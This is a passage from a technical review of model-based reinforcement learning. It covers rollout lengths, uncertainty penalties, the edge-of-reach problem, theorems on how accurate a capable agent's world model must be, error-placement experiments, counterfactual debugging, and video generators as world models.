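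Their theory at first gave no reason to use a model, because it assumed that the model's errors would grow quickly as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. Under that assumption, the best rollout length was zero. They then measured this growth and found that it was slower with more training data. With the measured rate in the formula, short rollouts could be worthwhile.

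On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but gave worse results, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot task, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

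A rollout of a few steps is enough to train a policy for a 1,000-step task because the system also learns to estimate the value of each state. It adds this estimate to the rewards from the rollout to account for the steps it doesn't imagine. Errors in either the value estimate or the transition model can therefore lead to a worse policy.

Janner and colleagues found that predicted and actual returns on Hopper were highly correlated, and that the model tended to underestimate returns across their tasks. They concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step, also found only small differences between predicted and actual returns, but tested this on only one task with three training runs. These checks are reassuring about the policies the systems chose. They can't rule out exploitation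 in the sense of a wrong ranking, because the model may have underestimated the return of a better policy, which the system then rejected.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

The other remedy lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed it for offline learning by replacing the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

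where u(s, a) estimates the error in the model's prediction for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return that the model predicts for a policy is never higher than its real return. The planner then can't choose a policy because the model overestimates it.

Yu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much return this caution can lose. The chosen policy's real return is at least that of any other policy, minus twice the total penalty the other policy would incur in the model. The policy that collected the data should incur only small penalties, because the model was trained on the states that policy visits, so the planner should do at least about as well as that policy.

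In the example, a 6-point penalty on each unfamiliar plan almost always makes the planner choose the familiar plan, even with 1,000 alternatives. But suppose one unfamiliar plan is worth 14 and the model predicts this correctly. The penalty lowers its score to 8, so the planner still chooses the familiar plan and gets 4 points less than it could have.

The theory can require a very large λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and u measured as total variation, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from a step's reward, which is at most 1. In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned λ. They trained an ensemble of networks and used the largest spread that any of them predicted for the next state as u. They acknowledged that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. For example, if all the networks predict the wrong outcome for a grasp with little spread, the penalty will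 be too small to stop the planner from choosing that grasp.

The penalty still worked well in most tests. It raised MBPO's average score on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the largest gain was from 9.7 to 63.3. The score fell from 56.0 to 23.7 on the remaining set, where simply imitating the recordings scored 111.9. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle after learning only from recordings of running straight ahead. The penalty raised its return from 14 to 2,531, which was higher than the return of the best recorded run.

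### Were the penalties correcting model errors?

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned transition model with the true one. With no model error left, the penalties fell to zero. The methods then failed completely on most tasks, although performance should have improved if model error had been the only problem.

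The short rollouts caused this. Suppose every rollout lasts five steps, and a room is five steps from the nearest recorded state. The room can appear only at the end of a rollout, so the system never tries an action from there and never corrects its estimate of the room's value. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for the room, and the overestimate spreads to the states that lead there. Sims and colleagues call states like the room "edge-of-reach" states.

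Sims and colleagues also checked whether errors in the predicted rewards could explain the enormous value estimates. The predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to do so, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. They conclude that the penalties had worked mainly by discouraging the policy from heading for edge-of-reach states. With these planners, correcting every error in the transition model made the system do worse, and the search was still finding an overestimate in the value estimates. Sims and colleagues' own method, which makes those estimates more pessimistic, kept working with the true model.

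Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) then tried doing without either remedy in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their system, NEUBAY, trains a policy on an ensemble of 100 models, using one model for each rollout. The policy can remember what has happened so far, so it can learn to work out which model best fits its environment. Suppose the recordings cover one slot machine that pays out half the time, and nobody has tried a second machine. A planner with a large enough uncertainty penalty never tries the second machine. NEUBAY tries it briefly, losing a little if the machine is worse and gaining much more if it is better.

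NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, rather than after a fixed number of steps, so rollouts often last hundreds of steps. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already argued for setting the length by the model's local accuracy instead of a fixed schedule. Long rollouts make the policy depend less on the value estimate at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has 95% of its weight after 5 steps but 8% after 256.

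When Ni and colleagues made NEUBAY stop its rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the recorded data, its average score on 12 simulated-robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The value estimates were far too high in the runs that collapsed, as expected from Sims and colleagues' explanation. MBPO did succeed with short rollouts, but it kept collecting real data, which probably helped to correct its value estimates.

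The result also doesn't show that penalties are unnecessary. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average on those 12 datasets, and the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. But on one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best method with built-in pessimism averaged 83.6, slightly above NEUBAY. On a set of maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best of the other methods that learn a transition model scored 64.9, and that method also has built-in pessimism. NEUBAY did best when the recordings were poor, because staying close to poor recordings means repeating bad behaviour.

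Both older remedies remain in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches short rollouts to limit the build-up of errors, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. Some recent work focuses instead on repairing the model. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) keeps the deployed policy cautious but studies where a system should run its real-world trials to improve the model most, and *RENEW* (2026) tries to repair exploited errors using preferences.

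The planner's failures are a good source of data for such repairs, because they show which errors the search has found. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* ran its cube-moving planner, retrained the world model on the results, including the missed grasps, and then retrained the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another after two rounds. The false grasps became much rarer, but a retrained planner can find new errors, and the paper does not establish when exploitation will return.

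## How accurate must the model of a successful agent be?

So far we have worked out how well a planner does with a model whose errors are known. We can also start from an agent that does well and work out what it must have learned. Many capable systems have no separate transition model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they don't need one, because a machine that keeps sensing its surroundings can use the world as its own best model. If he was right, we can infer little from an agent's success about how accurately it represents the world.

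Richens and colleagues point out that a 1970 proof by Conant and Ashby shows much less than people often think. People take it to show that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system, which seems to contradict Brooks. It shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to a given state with the same action every time. A controller that takes the same action in every state also fits that description. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a different theorem, which quantifies how accurate a successful agent's model must be.

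### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. The simplest goal is to reach some state now, in the next step or eventually. A longer goal chains several of these subgoals in order, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

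When a goal offers two alternatives, the agent's first action can show which one it is pursuing. Suppose the robot vacuum must either flash a red light and then snag on the rug at most k times in 25 crossings, or flash a green light and then snag more than k times. The true chance of a snag is 5% per crossing. For k = 0, the robot should flash green, because the chance of 25 crossings without a snag is only 28%. For k = 1, it should flash red, because the chance of at most one snag is 64%. An observer who sees the robot switch from green to red at k = 1 can estimate the chance of a snag as 1/25, or 4%, without watching any crossings or knowing how the robot works.

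Now suppose the robot believes the chance of a snag is 10%. It switches only at k = 2, so for k = 1 it flashes green and succeeds 36% of the time instead of 64%. The same error was harmless when the robot only had to choose between the rug and the kitchen. If it believes the chance is 20%, it switches at k = 5. For k = 4, it succeeds less than 1% of the time instead of 99%.

Each crossing counts as two subgoals, one for driving onto the rug and one for the result, and the light adds one more. A goal with 25 crossings therefore has a depth of 51. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ from the agent's choices differs from the true transition probability P by at most

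|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a perfect agent (d = 0) and n = 51, the formula gives a maximum error of √(0.5/50) = 0.10 for an event with a probability of 0.5. This bound is loose for a perfect agent, which switches at the median number of events. That median is within one event of the mean, so the error is at most 1/25, or 0.04.

For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, and the agent can be this wrong. As long as the chance of a snag is below 2.7%, 25 crossings without a snag are more likely than not, so the robot should flash red for every k, just as it should if snags were impossible. If the true chance is 1%, a robot that believes snags are impossible will therefore make the right choice every time.

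An agent can be quite unsuccessful and still need an accurate model. With d = 0.9, it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. This requirement is stronger than it sounds because the agent must meet it for every goal. The robot that succeeded less than 1% of the time instead of 99% would violate it. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error bound at d = 0.9 is 0.32 at depth 51 and falls to 0.10 at depth 501.

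### Immediate goals and an experiment

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals don't need to know the transition probabilities. To be in the hall at the next step, the robot has to know which action is most likely to take it there, but not whether that action works 51% or 99% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal and none of them limits what the probabilities could be. Brooks's view therefore remains tenable for a machine that only has to pick the best next step.

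To test their method, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using simpler goals than those in the proof. At a goal depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. For the most trained agents, raising the depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it to 600 lowered it only to 0.031. Presumably most of the remaining error came from the agents rather than the estimation method.

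Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the estimates were still fairly accurate. Each agent planned with an explicit transition model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour. It doesn't test Brooks's claim, which is about agents without one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate. The limit on the model's average error then has one part that shrinks as the number of trials grows and another that is always at least as large as the average failure rate. An agent with a low average failure rate can therefore still have a few very large errors in its model. For example, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions (combinations of state, action and next state), and an agent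 could be completely wrong about 40 of them and still fail only about 2% of the time.

### Agents that can't see the whole state

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent observes the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two lights succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but an observer learns nothing about the probabilities from its choices. An observer can still estimate them, though less precisely, when the agent's failure rate is below one half. With 25 crossings and a perfect agent, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.5 rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

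More surprisingly, the bound is the same for an agent whose sensors can't tell any states apart, because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually drive onto the rug 25 times, and it needs to know the chance of a snag only when it chooses its light. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking longer. The result can also fail if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. If a robot's sensors always give the same reading, it can do as well as possible at every goal about its readings while knowing nothing about the transitions. The extension therefore covers agents whose success is judged by someone who sees the world better than they do.

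Nayebi considers goals in which the agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to certain observations. If the agent only has to bet for or against, it needs to know only whether the probability is above or below one half, so a perfect record doesn't show whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Suppose the agent instead chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it chooses correctly for 50 lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, its choices reveal the event's probability to within 0.01. But if its average failure rate is even 0.1%, the guarantee allows a typical error of nearly 0.05.

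Nayebi also calculates how much an agent loses by forgetting something that affects its bets. Suppose a corridor door normally opens 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time after the caretaker has locked it, and the two situations are equally common. A robot that doesn't remember whether the caretaker locked the door must place the same bet in both, so it wins half its bets when it could win 90%. An agent that loses few enough of these bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two situations.

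### Changes in the environment

An agent may succeed at many goals in one environment even though its world model has errors that appear only when the environment changes. Suppose a doctor knows that infections and fevers tend to occur together, but not which causes which. The doctor can use a patient's temperature to judge whether there is an infection. Then the doctor moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. A normal temperature is no longer reassuring there, but the doctor can work this out only by knowing that infection causes fever.

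Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents in this position in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They tell the agent what has changed, such as a treatment that cures a disease or causes side effects, and the agent must decide well without practising in the new environment. They proved that if the agent's regret is low under a large enough set of changes, an observer can use its decisions to work out an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which others and how strongly. The observer mixes two changes in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision flips, much as we found the value of k at which the robot changed its light.

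A perfect agent's causal model is exact in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. If an agent has a small regret, the errors in its model's probabilities are at most proportional to that regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can keep its regret low under these changes to the environment, with regret at most proportional to the model's errors.

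Richens and Everitt's proof covers a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, but not a course of treatment in which each dose changes the patient's condition. They expect it to extend to such cases. The proof also assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is more than we could expect of any real doctor. They think an agent that copes with fewer changes would still need some causal knowledge, but less.

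### Does the agent use the model we recover?

An observer may recover a transition model from an agent's choices even if no part of the agent represents one. Suppose an engineer who knows the environment makes a table of the correct light for every goal in the proof. With 2,000 transitions and 25 goals for each, the table has 50,000 entries. If a machine looked up each light in this table and navigated using a second table, an observer could recover every transition probability to within the bound from the machine's choices, even though nothing in the machine would predict the next state.

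A table is much less practical if the agent has to handle every goal up to a given depth. Cifuentes points out that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so even the number of digits in that number grows exponentially. A compact model is a much more plausible way to handle them all, but this argument is about storage and isn't part of the theorem. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. To show that the agent uses the model, researchers would need a causal test on its internal activity, of the kind Li and colleagues ask for.

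The method can also underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent with an accurate model may plan badly. But if the agent acts consistently on its beliefs, the same questions reveal those beliefs, including the false ones. For example, a robot that puts the chance of a snag at 10% switches lights at k = 2, which gives an estimate of 2/25, or 8%.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues also assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change, and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This last assumption excludes permanent damage. If the courier robot is destroyed on its first trip across the bridge, it can't make 24 more. The goals count only success and failure, without penalties, so we can't use the theorem to work out how accurately the robot must know the risk of destruction. An error of 0.008 in that risk was enough to send it by the wrong route. Nayebi's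 lotteries work for events that can happen only once, but the smallest of 50 evenly spaced lotteries has a 1% chance of winning, so even a perfect record of choices would not show whether the robot puts the risk at 0.002 or 0.01.

### More tasks, fewer harmless errors

One task is enough to make an error harmful, so adding tasks can make more errors harmful but never fewer. How many more depends on which tasks we add.

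Cifuentes proved that goals much simpler than the counting ones are enough to recover the transition probabilities of an agent that doesn't choose at random. The vacuum's goal, for example, could be either to snag on the next crossing or to make s crossings in a row without a snag. If the chance of a snag is 5%, then 58 crossings in a row without one are slightly more likely than a snag on the next crossing, and 59 are slightly less likely. A robot that always chooses the more likely alternative has to know the chance of a snag very precisely to switch alternatives at the right value of s.

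We can now compare how wrong the robot may be about the snag, with a true chance of 0.05, before it makes a wrong choice:

| Tasks | Estimates that cause no loss |
|---|---|
| Choosing between the rug and the kitchen | 0 to 0.15 |
| Counting goals with 25 crossings | 0.027 to 0.066 |
| One snag, or up to 59 crossings in a row without one | 0.0496 to 0.0503 |

Few people would ask a robot vacuum to do the last of these tasks, and rarer events require even longer ones. If the chance of a snag were 1%, the robot would have to compare the chance of one snag with the chance of about 458 crossings in a row without one. Ordinary tasks usually depend on more facts, rather than on more precise knowledge of one fact. This also leaves fewer errors harmless. The same was true of value-equivalent models, which could be wrong in fewer ways as the set of policies and value functions grew, and of Worden's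 animals, which use one map for many purposes.

However, as Nayebi observes, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. A robot can succeed at many different jobs downstairs even if its map of the attic is completely wrong. If a system succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, we can expect its model to be roughly right about what those tasks have in common, such as where the system is and what its usual actions do. Its success is much weaker evidence that the model is right about rare events, even those with the largest penalties.

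## What happens when errors are placed in different parts of a model?

The theorems prove that a large error can be harmless and a small one harmful, but they don't identify which errors cause failures in practice. Some researchers have put errors of a known size into chosen parts of a model and counted how often the agent then fails. Others have started from a failure and replaced the model's predictions piece by piece to find which ones caused it.

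### Equal errors in a key-and-door world

Wang and colleagues deliberately placed errors in a model of the key-and-door grid where an irrelevant colour later came to mark the goal. A wall with a single door divides the 8 × 8 grid. The agent has 60 steps to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal, which takes 11 to 13 steps by the best route. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are distractors, such as the colour and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

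In the main tests, the planner searches four moves ahead. It runs all 256 possible sequences through the model and looks up the true value of each predicted end state in a table, which covers only the relevant features and rounds each position to the nearest cell. The planner then makes the first move of the best sequence and plans again from the actual resulting state.

Wang and colleagues made 48 models by taking the true rules of the grid and adding random noise to the predictions, with eight levels of noise in the relevant features and six in the distractors. They also trained seven neural networks on recorded moves. For all 55 models, they measured the *decision-relevant prediction error*,

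DRPE = E[ (1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j (ŝ_{t,j} − s_{t,j})² ]

where s_{t,j} is the true value of feature j after t steps, ŝ_{t,j} is the model's prediction and H is 10 steps. The weights w_j add up to 1 and are zero for the distractors. With equal weights on all twelve features, the same formula gives the total error.

To set the weights, the researchers changed one feature at a time and calculated the effect on the best achievable return. The agent's horizontal position got the largest weight (0.29) and the door the smallest (0.10). But giving all six relevant features the same weight ranked the models just as well.

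Across the 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.84 for decision-relevant error and −0.25 for total error. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose, and 0 would mean no trend. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal in 97% of runs with the first, which had noise only in the distractors, and in 37% with the second, which had most of its noise in the relevant features.

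These are the results for six of the eight levels of relevant noise, which the researchers measured in cells per step:

| Relevant noise | Decision-relevant error | Total error, from least to most distractor noise | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 to 1.864 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.030 to 1.874 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.059 to 1.903 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.081 to 1.924 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 0.171 | 0.106 to 1.950 | 46% |
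| 0.35 | 0.235 | 0.138 to 1.982 | 37% |

Small errors in the relevant features did no harm because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. With noise of 0.10 cells per step, a predicted coordinate is typically 0.20 cells off after four steps and rounds to the wrong cell only about 1% of the time. With noise of 0.35, it is typically 0.70 cells off and rounds to the wrong cell nearly half the time, so the planner often looks up the value of a cell where the agent won't be.

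The correlations partly reflect the design of the experiment. The planner never uses the distractors, so noise in them could not have lowered task success, and Wang and colleagues accept that decisions depend on decision-relevant features by definition. The weak correlation for total error also depends on how much distractor noise they chose to add. Among the eight models with no added distractor noise, total error ranks the models well, rising from 0.020 to 0.138 as success falls from 97% to 37%. Total error becomes misleading when models differ greatly in their errors on features the planner doesn't use.

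On the 48 noise models, a measure based on value correlated with success as strongly as decision-relevant error did, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The measure is the squared difference between the true values of the predicted and actual states. We would expect this correlation from the regret rule, but the measure requires knowing the value of every state, while decision-relevant error requires only a list of relevant features.

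That list must not include distractors. Adding the colour weakened the correlation across the 48 models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out three relevant features made no difference, but only because the noise was equally strong in all six, so the noise level in any one of them matched the level in the others. The researchers also tried to estimate the weights from data, but this failed, and the resulting measure was no better than total error.

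### A new task, a deeper search and lasting errors

When the task changed so that colour distinguished the goal from a hazard, success with the colour-noise model fell from 97% to 82%. Of its 240 runs, 197 reached the goal, 35 ended in the hazard and 8 ran out of time. The goal earns 1 point and the hazard loses 1, so the average return without discounting was (197 − 35)/240 = 0.675, a larger drop than the one in success rate. After the researchers recalculated the weights for the new task, decision-relevant error correctly identified the model that would fail. It was 0.214 for the colour-noise model and 0 for the model with noise in the other distractor.

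Distractor noise was harmless whether the planner searched one, two or four steps ahead, while relevant noise did more damage in the deeper searches.

Errors that persisted from one step to the next were sometimes less harmful than independent ones. With relevant noise of 0.25, success was 67% when the noise was independent at each step, 48% when it was moderately persistent and 74% when it was highly persistent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planner partly compensates for a lasting offset because it restarts from the true state at every step.

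### Where the measure failed

The seven neural networks gave much less encouraging results. They differed in how much data they had and which predictions their training emphasised. The planner searched two steps ahead.

| Training emphasis | Recorded moves | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally | 20,000 | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Key pickups and door openings | 20,000 | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
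| Less weight on relevant features | 20,000 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 40% |
| More weight on relevant features | 20,000 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Relevant features only | 20,000 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
| All features equally | 12,000 | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |
| All features equally | 4,000 | 0.187 | 0.125 | 47% |

Neither error measure ranked these seven models correctly by success. Both had a rank correlation with success of +0.43, so the less accurate models did slightly better, although seven models are too few to establish a trend. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 70% for the model with the highest.

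The worst result came when training ignored the distractors altogether. Wang and colleagues attribute it to drift, in which the model's imagined states moved away from any in its training data. The error measures did not detect this drift because they average over the kinds of moves in the recordings, while the planner tries every possible sequence of moves. Grimm and colleagues had found that small models led to better policies when training concentrated on what the planner needs. Ignoring irrelevant features can therefore help, but simply dropping them from the training objective was evidently a bad way to do it.

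An error on a single event can decide the outcome, as happened with a separate network trained on 12,000 random moves that rarely included picking up the key. When the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of only 0.19 for the "carrying" feature, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every imagined route through the wall therefore failed, so the agent wandered on the wrong side and did not reach the goal in any run. Yet the network's average error for "carrying" was 0.070, slightly lower than a competent network's 0.080, because the test data contained few pickups. Its total error was similar to that of noise models that succeeded 97% of the time.

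The most successful of the seven networks was trained with extra weight on key pickups and door openings, and it succeeded 79% of the time. The ordinary network succeeded 75% of the time, a difference within the experiment's margin of error. The learned models also made errors in the same direction over many imagined steps, which sent the agent in circles. Wang and colleagues had to add random noise to the predictions during planning to prevent this, so some extra error was useful for these models.

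### Finding the steps that caused a failure

If one event can ruin a task without affecting the averages, a designer needs to find that event. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding it after a failure. They take a policy that does well in a world model, run it in the real environment and record what happens. If the return is lower than the model predicted, they replay the run with the model's dynamics at some steps and the real dynamics at the others, keeping the chance events of the original run as far as possible. The change in return shows how much the chosen steps contributed to the shortfall.

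Replacing one step at a time can miss errors that matter. Suppose a robot carries a parcel worth 10 points over two patches of ice that its model doesn't include, and either patch is enough to break the parcel. Removing both patches gains 10 points, but removing only one gains nothing, so testing each patch separately would make both seem harmless.

Li and colleagues therefore divide the credit using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Here each step is a player. Write Y(Z) for the return when the model replaces reality at the steps in a set Z. If we switch the steps over to the model one by one in a random order, the credit for step t is the average of

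Y(Z ∪ {t}) − Y(Z)

where Z is the set of steps already switched when t's turn comes. Each patch of ice gets 5 points, because it is the second to go in half of the orders, and only then does the return rise.

A 1,750-step run has 2^1750 possible sets of steps, far too many to try. The method therefore starts by treating each half of the run as a single player. It drops any half that gets almost no credit, splits each remaining half in two, and repeats. After 11 rounds, it has narrowed the search to single steps.

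In the main experiment, a trained agent plays the video game Pong. The ordinary game serves as the world model, and a version in which the screen sometimes goes black serves as the real world. The agent scores 21 in the ordinary game and 15 with the blackouts. There were 15 blackouts according to the main text, but ten according to an appendix. Removing just two of them, at steps 536 and 1311, restores the score to 21. The blackout at step 536 didn't affect the score until about step 600, so someone who examined only the step where the agent lost the point would have missed the cause.

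In Pong runs of other lengths, Li and colleagues inserted 10 or 20 blackouts, and again only one or two mattered. The agent made up for the rest with its next few paddle movements. Similarly, in CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, gusts of wind shortened about ten jumps in a run of 1,000 steps, and two of those jumps accounted for the whole loss. An agent that keeps observing its surroundings can evidently recover from many surprises, as we would expect from the bounds for recoverable errors.

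The recursive search also needed much less computation. For Pong runs of 300 steps, it needed 34 replays, while the non-recursive version needed about 4,200. For runs of 3,000 steps, it needed 156, while the non-recursive version failed to find the steps within its limit of 5,000 replays. In a simple grid where the researchers subtracted points at up to five known steps, the recursive search found those steps in runs of up to a million steps.

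The search is efficient only when there are few harmful steps. The computation required roughly doubles with each additional harmful step, so a run with 20 would be impractical. The search can also miss a harmful step if a helpful surprise occurs nearby. If one surprise loses the agent 2 points and another in the same block gains it 2, the block gets no credit and the search drops both. Li and colleagues argue that helpful surprises are rare, because any departure from the model usually hurts a policy trained to do its best in it.

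A more serious practical limitation is that Li and colleagues ran the method on modified games, without any learned world models. They could save a game and restart it from any point, which isn't possible with a robot in a real kitchen.

The credit for a step can also be much larger than the gain from correcting the model. It measures how much more reward the agent would have earned if the world had behaved as the model predicted, but a designer can usually change only the model. A model that correctly includes random blackouts can't prevent them, though it might help the agent prepare, for example by keeping the paddle near the middle.

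### Video generators as world models

In a small grid, the experimenter knows which features matter. Video generators predict whole images, and nobody has a complete list of what a robot needs from each one. Researchers therefore compare ways of grading a generator to see which best predicts the robot's success.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used image and video generators as world models for simulated robots. One program proposes several plans, and the generator produces the views the robot would see under each. A second program scores these views, the robot carries out the best plan, and the cycle repeats. In the four tasks, the robot had to recognise a partly hidden object, find where a photograph was taken, answer questions about a building and move objects with an arm.

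The imagined views often helped. With the same program proposing plans, the robot recognised 50.3% of objects without a world model and 64.8% with the best generator, Runway Gen4. But generators with sharper, more attractive images did not reliably make the robot more successful. Success was more closely related to "controllability", which Zhang and colleagues measured by how well the predicted views matched what the robot would really see after the same actions.

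This suggests that predicting the consequences of actions matters more than making realistic-looking images. In support of this, extra training on recordings of actions and the resulting views raised the recognition rate of one generator, Wan2.1, from 58.3% to 62.6%, and its success at finding the photographed place from 38.2% to 45.1%. These results don't show that accuracy is unimportant, because the measure of controllability is itself a measure of prediction error.

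The generators helped less with tasks that required moving objects. When a vision-language model proposed the plans, the best generator raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, about four more successes in 200 attempts, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact and precise motion. However, the same generator raised a weaker planner's success from 24.0% to 44.7%, so its predictions were good enough to help a planner with worse proposals.

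A video generator can also produce training videos for a robot, and errors in them may teach the robot the wrong behaviour. In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared generated videos of robots with real recordings of the same tasks. They counted objects that appear from nowhere (weighted 10), vanish (8), drift from their true position (3) or jump (5), and combined the counts into a severity score from 0 to 1. The weights reflect how much harm they expected each kind of error to do.

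Which of the five generators did best depended on the recordings. Cosmos Predict2 had the lowest severity (0.396) on 92 clips of a humanoid robot picking up and placing objects, but the highest (0.699) on 210 clips of a two-armed robot in a kitchen. HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked third on the first set and first on the second. Cosmos Predict2 had been trained specifically for robotics, and Khose and colleagues suggest that this helped in familiar settings but hurt in unfamiliar ones.

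Khose and colleagues then checked whether the severity score predicts a robot's success, using Predict2 and its successor, Predict2.5. On the humanoid clips, Predict2.5 invented more objects but placed them more stably. The team adapted both generators to control a simulated robot and tested them on LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks. Predict2 succeeded in 95.45% of attempts and Predict2.5 in 86.70%. The gap was widest on the longest tasks, where Predict2 succeeded in 89.6% of attempts and Predict2.5 in 69.4%.

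This result agrees with the severity scores from the humanoid clips, but it is weak evidence. Khose and colleagues point out that it tests only one pair of generators, and that any score has an even chance of ranking two generators correctly. The severity scores from the kitchen clips would have ranked them incorrectly, because Predict2.5 had a slightly lower severity there. The experiment also didn't isolate invented objects as the cause, since the two generators differ in other ways.

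### When the planner is at fault

A failure can look like an error in the world model when the planner has scored the predictions badly. In the navigation task, Zhang and colleagues first used a vision-language model to choose among the predicted views. Replacing it with a simple rule that picks the plan whose predicted view looks most like the goal photograph raised success from 43.1% to 47.9% with the same generator. Keeping the vision-language model and switching to a generator about nine times as large raised success only to 45.1%.

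Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied a mistake in how plans are scored. Many planners look ahead H steps but carry out only the first K before planning again. If they score each plan by its predicted state after H steps, the score depends on a state that the robot may never reach under that plan. Suppose a robot plans ten steps and carries out three. A plan that waits for three steps and then hurries to the goal gets the same score as one that sets off at once. If the robot chooses the waiting plan every time, it never moves.

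Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state after K steps instead repaired planning on two standard tasks, and that adding up costs along the way substantially repaired a broader set, so the world models had already been usable. On TwoRoom Far Door, a deceptive navigation task, the best version of this kind of scoring succeeded only 26.5% of the time, while a planner that chose intermediate waypoints and used a separate controller to reach them succeeded between 78.8% and 92.7% of the time. Anyone who had tested only the first planner might have concluded that the model was too inaccurate for the task.

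*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell where such a failure comes from. The method takes a task that the planner failed and a sequence of actions known to solve it, then uses the model's predictions to calculate the planner's score for that sequence. If the known solution scores better than everything the planner tried, the planner would have chosen it had the search found it. If the planner tried something that scores better than the known solution, the scores are misleading.

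On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, failures usually came from the search. The known solution scored better than everything the planner had tried in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never did. Errors in the model's predictions had made the scoring rule little better than guessing, which would favor a successful plan over a failed one 50% of the time. The rule did so 54% of the time with predicted outcomes, and 94% of the time when Jia and colleagues gave it the real outcomes.

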